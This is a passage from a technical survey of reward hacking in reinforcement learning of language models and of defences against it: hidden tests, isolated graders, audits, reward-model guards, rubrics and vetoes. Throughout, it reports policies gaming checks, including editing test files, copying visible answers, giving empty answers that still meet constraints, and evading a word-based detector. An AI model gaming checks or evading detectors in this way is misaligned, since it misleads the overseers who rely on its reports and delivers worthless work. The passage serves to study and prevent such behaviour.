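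### Hidden and varied tests

If a policy has access to the tests, it can write a program that recognises their inputs and returns the expected results. Hiding the tests prevents this. Developers can include hidden tests in the reward to make the check harder to pass, or keep them out of the reward to measure gaming independently.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses withheld tests to measure reward hacking. The benchmark holds back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. An agent that copies the answers to the visible tests will usually fail the withheld ones.

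Failing hidden tests does not prove cheating, however. In the larger experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a language-model judge labelled each passing solution as honest or not. When training penalised exploits strongly, roughly two in five of the honest passing solutions failed hidden tests, often because of ordinary bugs. Conversely, the dataset contained 150 shortcut solutions that passed the hidden tests. Hidden tests are therefore a better measure of whether a program works than of what the policy was trying to do.

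A policy rewarded for passing hidden tests still has some incentive to exploit them, because it learns from which programs pass. If the hidden tests for a whole class of problems never include an empty list, training won't favour programs that handle one correctly over programs that crash on it. Varying the tests makes such gaps less consistent.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, give direct evidence that varying the task can work. They gave models labelled examples and asked for a logical rule that explains them. Models trained with checkable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed each example's label instead of finding a rule. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the output gave the right labels for those examples. Helff and colleagues did not find this shortcut in models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

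Their remedy checks the same output against another task with an identical logical structure. Suppose the rule is that every train with a red carriage goes east. The rule still works if someone renames the trains, but a list of which named trains go east does not. In controlled training experiments, the original checker produced the shortcut and the stricter one eliminated it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers trained the policy themselves and varied the check. The remedy needs tasks that a program can rewrite without changing the right answer, which is easy for logical puzzles but much harder for a large software project.

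### Keeping the grader out of reach

Hidden tests offer little protection if the policy can change the program that runs them. It is safest to run the policy's code in its own environment and compare the results somewhere the code cannot reach. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, the loophole was that the policy's code could overwrite part of the evaluation code. The same model trained without the loophole exploited it in about 0% of outputs.

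Jiang and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B took shortcuts before any reinforcement learning. With a neutral prompt and permission to edit the test file, it did so in 19.5% of attempts, nearly always by changing the tests. With a read-only test file, the rate was 0.9%. The comparison used different sets of problems, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The training software can also overwrite the test files before grading, so that an agent's edits to them have no effect. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, does this but still records the edits as evidence of intent. The paper also counts it as reward hacking when an agent obtains the hidden tests from a later version of the code or over a network, even if it never uses them. Isolation therefore has to keep agents from reading the hidden tests as well as from editing the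 test files.

Isolation does not stop a policy from copying answers it is allowed to see. Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with read-only tests. When training included no penalty, 82 to 91% of the passing solutions were shortcuts. Their prompts explicitly allowed shortcuts, so these rates would probably be lower with ordinary instructions.

### Auditing the check before training

Developers can look for flaws in a checker by giving it outputs they know are wrong, as Ray did with deliberately faulty checkers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an audit can predict what happens in training.

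In one study, the task was to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation cites only the features that determined the decision, and all of them. The program was small enough for the researchers to calculate exactly how well an explanation met this standard, which gave them a true score. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed checks. Most of these checks return a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, but a program still computes the score by a fixed rule.

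Before training, they measured each check's selection error, meaning how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counted as half an error. The true score was 0.731 before reinforcement learning.

| What the check rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features and no others (exact) | 0 | 0.871 |
| Relevant features, without a penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
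| Enough features to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The check that rewarded citing enough features could always be passed by citing all of them. The policy learned to cite about eight features where three determined the decision, and its score from the check reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The check that tested only the decision had a much higher selection error, but the policy did not exploit it. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so the rewards within a group were usually equal, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the policy no learning signal.

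Auditors should therefore check how often a test makes mistakes and also whether it overrates something that the policy can easily do more of. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the training with other models and settings. The check for enough features did harm in all ten replications, and in seven the harm was clearly larger than the measurement error. The amount of harm varied too much to predict.

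Which flaws developers fix also matters. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their multiplication checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting policies differed by up to 38 percentage points in accuracy. They recommend looking first for wrong answers that the checker accepts and the starting model already gives to many different prompts. Sampling the model's outputs will reveal errors that an invented list of wrong answers might miss.

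### Auditing outputs that pass

An audit during training rechecks a sample of passing outputs with a more reliable method, such as having a person read the code or running a much larger test suite, to see which are correct.

If 1% of passing outputs are exploits, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. At 0.09%, the chance is only about 24%. A single audit at the start will therefore probably miss a rare exploit, but regular audits have a good chance of catching it as it becomes more common.

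*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses the audit results to correct training. The method estimates the parameter change that would make the wrong outputs in the audit less probable, then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate. If the checker never rejects a correct output, the pass rate equals the share of correct outputs plus the share of wrongly accepted ones, so any probability the wrongly accepted outputs lose goes to correct ones. If the audit covers only a sample, the estimate weights each wrong output by one divided by its chance of selection.

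In the digit-replacement task, this correction raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% to 97.2% when audits covered every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they covered a random quarter. Those audits were always right because a program could compare the whole answer with the reference. Human audits of long programs would be slower and less reliable, and a small sample could make the estimate so noisy that some corrections were in the wrong direction.

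A simpler response is to penalize outputs that an audit identifies as exploits, or to leave them out of the update. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, with a perfect detector, the penalty reduced exploitation to about 0% and leaving the exploits out reduced it to 0.9%. But when exploits were left out, the policy increasingly replaced the test function even when its solution was correct, because those outputs still earned a reward. With a detector that was 90% accurate, the penalty left an average exploitation rate of 15%, and one run learned the exploit.

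The penalty also has to outweigh the reward for passing. Jiang and colleagues subtracted λ times a detector's score, between 0 and 1, from the reward. With λ = 0.5, a typical exploit in one set of runs still earned about 0.56, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Shortcuts still made up 81% of passing solutions. With λ at 2 or 10, they fell to between 1 and 5%.

Auditing every output by hand is impractical in a large run, so developers may ask another language model to do it. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them free of exploits. GPT-5.2, the best model in their January 2026 tests, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. Both missed exploits and false alarms lower the score. Models had particular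 trouble with exploits they could recognise only by understanding the code's purpose. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on an automatic audit without human checks.

A policy can also learn to evade an automatic audit that feeds into the reward. Jiang and colleagues penalized shortcuts using a detector based on the words in the code. Between steps 121 and 240, shortcuts made up 46% of passing training solutions. The policy had largely stopped writing comments, and the detector gave 339 of the 344 shortcuts a score below 0.5. Their own detector, which uses the model's internal states, kept shortcuts at about 1% or less of passing solutions in comparable runs of up to 360 steps. A developer who uses any such detector still needs to audit a separate sample of outputs and keep those results out of the reward.

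## Tasks that only partial checks can cover

A program can test whether an explanation, a story or a piece of medical advice has stated properties, such as a certain word count or a required phrase, but it can't test whether the whole response is good. When the user has asked for those properties, a response that lacks one is worse, but a response can have them all and still be worthless.

### Answers that meet every constraint

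*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The prompt contains a Python function and asks for an explanation in which no word appears more than five times. A policy trained on the constraint check alone replied with only "config" and earned full credit. Before training, the same model had written a short explanation that also passed the check and that a judge rated 7 out of 10.

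Long responses can be just as empty. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) shows a policy's reply to a prompt that combined a word problem about flower prices with requirements for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords. The reply consisted only of the keywords, repeated in bold.

Leading models do this too. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Three judge models gave this answer an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the constraint. Among the models Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

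They also examined OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. That training stage included other tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint reward. The researchers' own training runs, which do isolate it, covered five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Across these setups, the share of IFBench prompts with a passing response rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

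Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a response must obey an awkward constraint, such as a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already passed before training, and the original responses to those prompts show that better answers were possible within the constraints.

### A reward model beside the constraint check

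Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models can follow constraints they have not trained on. A Python function checks each of its 58 types of constraint. For training they used 29 other types and the 25 from IFEval, an older benchmark. The basic reward adds up the constraints a response meets.

To stop policies from neglecting the request, they added a general reward model. If V is the reward from the constraint check and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

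- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With one constraint worth one point, a good response that passes earns 2, a poor one that passes earns 0.5, and any response that fails earns 0. With several constraints, a good response can outscore a poor one even if it misses a constraint. If each is worth a point, a good response that meets two of three earns 3, while a poor response that meets all three earns 2.5.

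The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint check alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint check plus reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval's general requests but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly lower" suggests. The two runs also differed in other settings, including the number of responses sampled per prompt, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

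### A likelihood bonus with a floor and a ceiling

Yoon and colleagues protect the request without a reward model or a judge. They start from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response. The reward uses the constraint check in place of the first term on the right but has nothing in place of the second, which measures how natural the response is as an answer to the request alone. They estimate this second term with ℓ, the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning assigns to the response, given the request without the constraints.

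Rewarding a high ℓ directly creates a new exploit, because the most predictable text is repetitive. Their method, CALIF, therefore sets two limits for each prompt. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The values of ℓ for these responses are the floor ℓ₀ and the ceiling ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints met, the reward is

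- v if ℓ < ℓ₀
- v + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

The training prompts have at most five constraints, so each one is worth at least 0.2 and the bonus can't make up for missing one. The bonus mainly separates responses that meet the same number of constraints. If the runs used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, even a tiny bonus would have a large effect in groups where every response has the same v. That may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality.

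The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Prompts passed | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Check alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Check plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
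| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

The two limits stop different exploits. The policy went back to very short answers without the floor and drifted toward longer, more predictable ones without the ceiling. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute, because the setting that restored quality to 3.98 left the pass rate at only 23.00%.

Averaged over all five setups, CALIF raised the pass rate from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. This gain in constraint-following was less than half the gain from the check alone. Some of the check's extra gain came from empty answers that a user would not want. But the bonus may also discourage good answers to hard constraints, because the frozen model is bound to assign a low probability to an explanation that never repeats a word.

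CALIF also improved results on three other benchmarks, which grade responses with lists of criteria. It beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the check alone did so in 14. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood with a 30-billion-parameter language-model judge, both models they tested got higher quality scores (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95) but lower pass rates. The judge reward had an advantage on quality because it used the same prompt as the final quality test.

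### Which signal should guard the other

In these tasks, a reward model or a likelihood limits the damage from a hard check, the reverse of the maths experiments, where a hard check limits the damage from a learned reward. Both combined rewards still give a bonus only when at least one constraint is satisfied, so the check formally remains a gate. But the model's score keeps the easiest exploit from increasing the reward.

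A check protects better against reward hacking when it is hard to pass without doing the task, as with the answer to a competition problem. A check that is easy to pass that way, such as a word count, needs an additional safeguard, like the discriminator in *Right in the Right Way*.

A guard can be much cruder than a reward that has to rank good outputs. A reward model that cannot reliably rank two decent explanations can still distinguish either of them from the word "config", so it makes sense to use the learned signal as a threshold. In the IFBench reward, a policy gains nothing by raising the reward model's score from 8 to 40, so training does little to push it toward the strange outputs that score 40. CALIF goes further and gives no reward at all above its ceiling.

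Before training, a developer could collect the outputs that score best on each signal and score them with the other. Combining the signals helps only where they disagree. A fluent explanation with the right number of words but a false central claim would pass the constraint check, get a high probability from the frozen model and perhaps get a high score from a reward model too.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) pairs constraint checks with a separate check that the response serves the user's intent. The researchers also use "trip wires", trap instructions that reveal whether a policy takes shortcuts, and report that exploitation fell significantly by this measure.

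### Rubrics and vetoes

For open-ended tasks, many developers replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a response. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. People can read a rubric and see what it leaves out, which they cannot do with a reward model. But Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that rubrics are written in natural language, so ambiguous wording can change the scores.

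A program can check some criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses deterministic verifiers where possible and a model for the other criteria. The model's verdicts are still a learned reward, even when each one is yes or no.

This is also true of vetoes. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by 1 for each anti-gaming criterion passed and by 0 for each one failed, so a single failure reduces the reward to zero. This rule is as strict as any gate, but the verdicts still come from a trained model, so a disguised exploit may get past it, as "{" got past the learned verifiers described earlier.

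Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, examined responses from their early runs that had suspiciously high rewards. They sorted the recurring tricks into types and wrote a defence rubric to use as a veto in later training. The rubric gives zero to any response that opens by praising the user's question or that praises itself, for example by calling itself comprehensive. They call this a deterministic filter, but the published version is a prompt for a language model. A program that searched for "great question" would be a hard check, though a policy could get round it with a different compliment.

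Huang and colleagues report that the defence prevented sudden reward spikes and allowed longer training, but they describe this effect only in words. Their finished model averaged 70.50 on seven open-ended benchmarks, up from 65.29 for the original model, but that gain reflects the whole training process and is weak evidence of the veto's effect.

Like any gate that gives failures a flat zero, a veto of this kind makes failing the better choice when the score is negative. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with

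z − v · max(z, 0)

where z is the learned preference reward and v is 1 if a detector finds a known exploit. A positive reward drops to zero and a negative one stays as it is. Avoiding the exploit earns no bonus, so the policy has no extra score to chase by satisfying the detectors.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a response for criteria it does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two failures. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong verifier, then graded the results with a panel of three leading models.

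One analysis of verifier errors covers 53,447 cases in which a verifier credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the response had stated it. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A better verifier therefore makes fewer of these errors but still makes all three types.

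To study omissions, the panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Only the instructions changed, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal. In ratings made without the rubric on a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

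A possible reason is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

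This evidence is correlational. The researchers trained only once in each setting and did not test whether rebalancing a rubric would restore quality. Overall quality in medicine fell less than half as much with the strong verifier as with the weak one, but even a perfect verifier would miss problems the rubric doesn't cover.

The same study proposes a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap normally narrows as the policy learns the rubric. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

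A rubric can also contain an incorrect criterion. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not settle. One question required the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. One criterion in a generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", confusing a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

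Across 150 such tasks, these attacks succeeded against 8 to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. These rates are uncertain. On a harder set of 45 tasks, the measured rate ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% when Qin and colleagues changed only the setup of the model that judged whether an answer was dishonest. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing defective rubrics before training, because methods that act during training leave the defects in place.

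### Criteria that must hold together

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious omission with several easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this causes much of the harm. In one example, a policy trained on medical rubrics mentions calling emergency services only after more than 2,000 characters of other advice.

The researchers tested the incentive before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

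Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has two criteria, an urgent referral and a reminder to drink water, each worth one point, and the policy gives the referral in 10% of its answers. If each criterion is scored separately and the points are added, including the reminder in every answer raises the average reward by one point. If both criteria must be met, it raises the average by only 0.2, because only the answers with the referral earn the group's two points. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

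The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training. A language model assigned both scores.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
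| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Changing only how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Both results are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most in this area.

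Partial credit and a single overall score from the judge each worked about as well as strict all-or-nothing groups, so the results do not show that strict grouping is the cause. These alternatives have in common only that no criterion earns points entirely on its own. Strictness also limited learning. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of sampled responses received identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

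Even ProRubric left the policy far below the original model on appropriateness. The groups' points are still added together, so a policy can score higher by writing more, and its answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. How well the method works also depends on the subject. On science tasks, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten criteria. On writing tasks, the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and the researchers do not know why.

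### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. They score every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as adding a tidy summary to count as "well organized", then raises the reward only some of the time.

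They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to other sets of questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model in science, the stronger judge's score averaged 50.4 late in training with the full rubric and 57.4 with about half the criteria missing. The gap between the two judges' scores shrank from 37.2 to 29.5 points. In medicine, the gain was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1. Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none, perhaps because the remaining lists no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

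The reason for the improvement is unclear. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, dropout changes only the scale of the advantages before GRPO normalises them, so its effect must come from added noise, which is greatest for responses that depend on a single criterion. They suggest the noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they offer this as an intuition and trained only once in each condition.

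Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, which makes randomly removing criteria less effective. If two duplicates each have an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8, so a developer who can regularly grade outputs with a stronger judge would gain more by stopping near the peak than by adding dropout and continuing to train.
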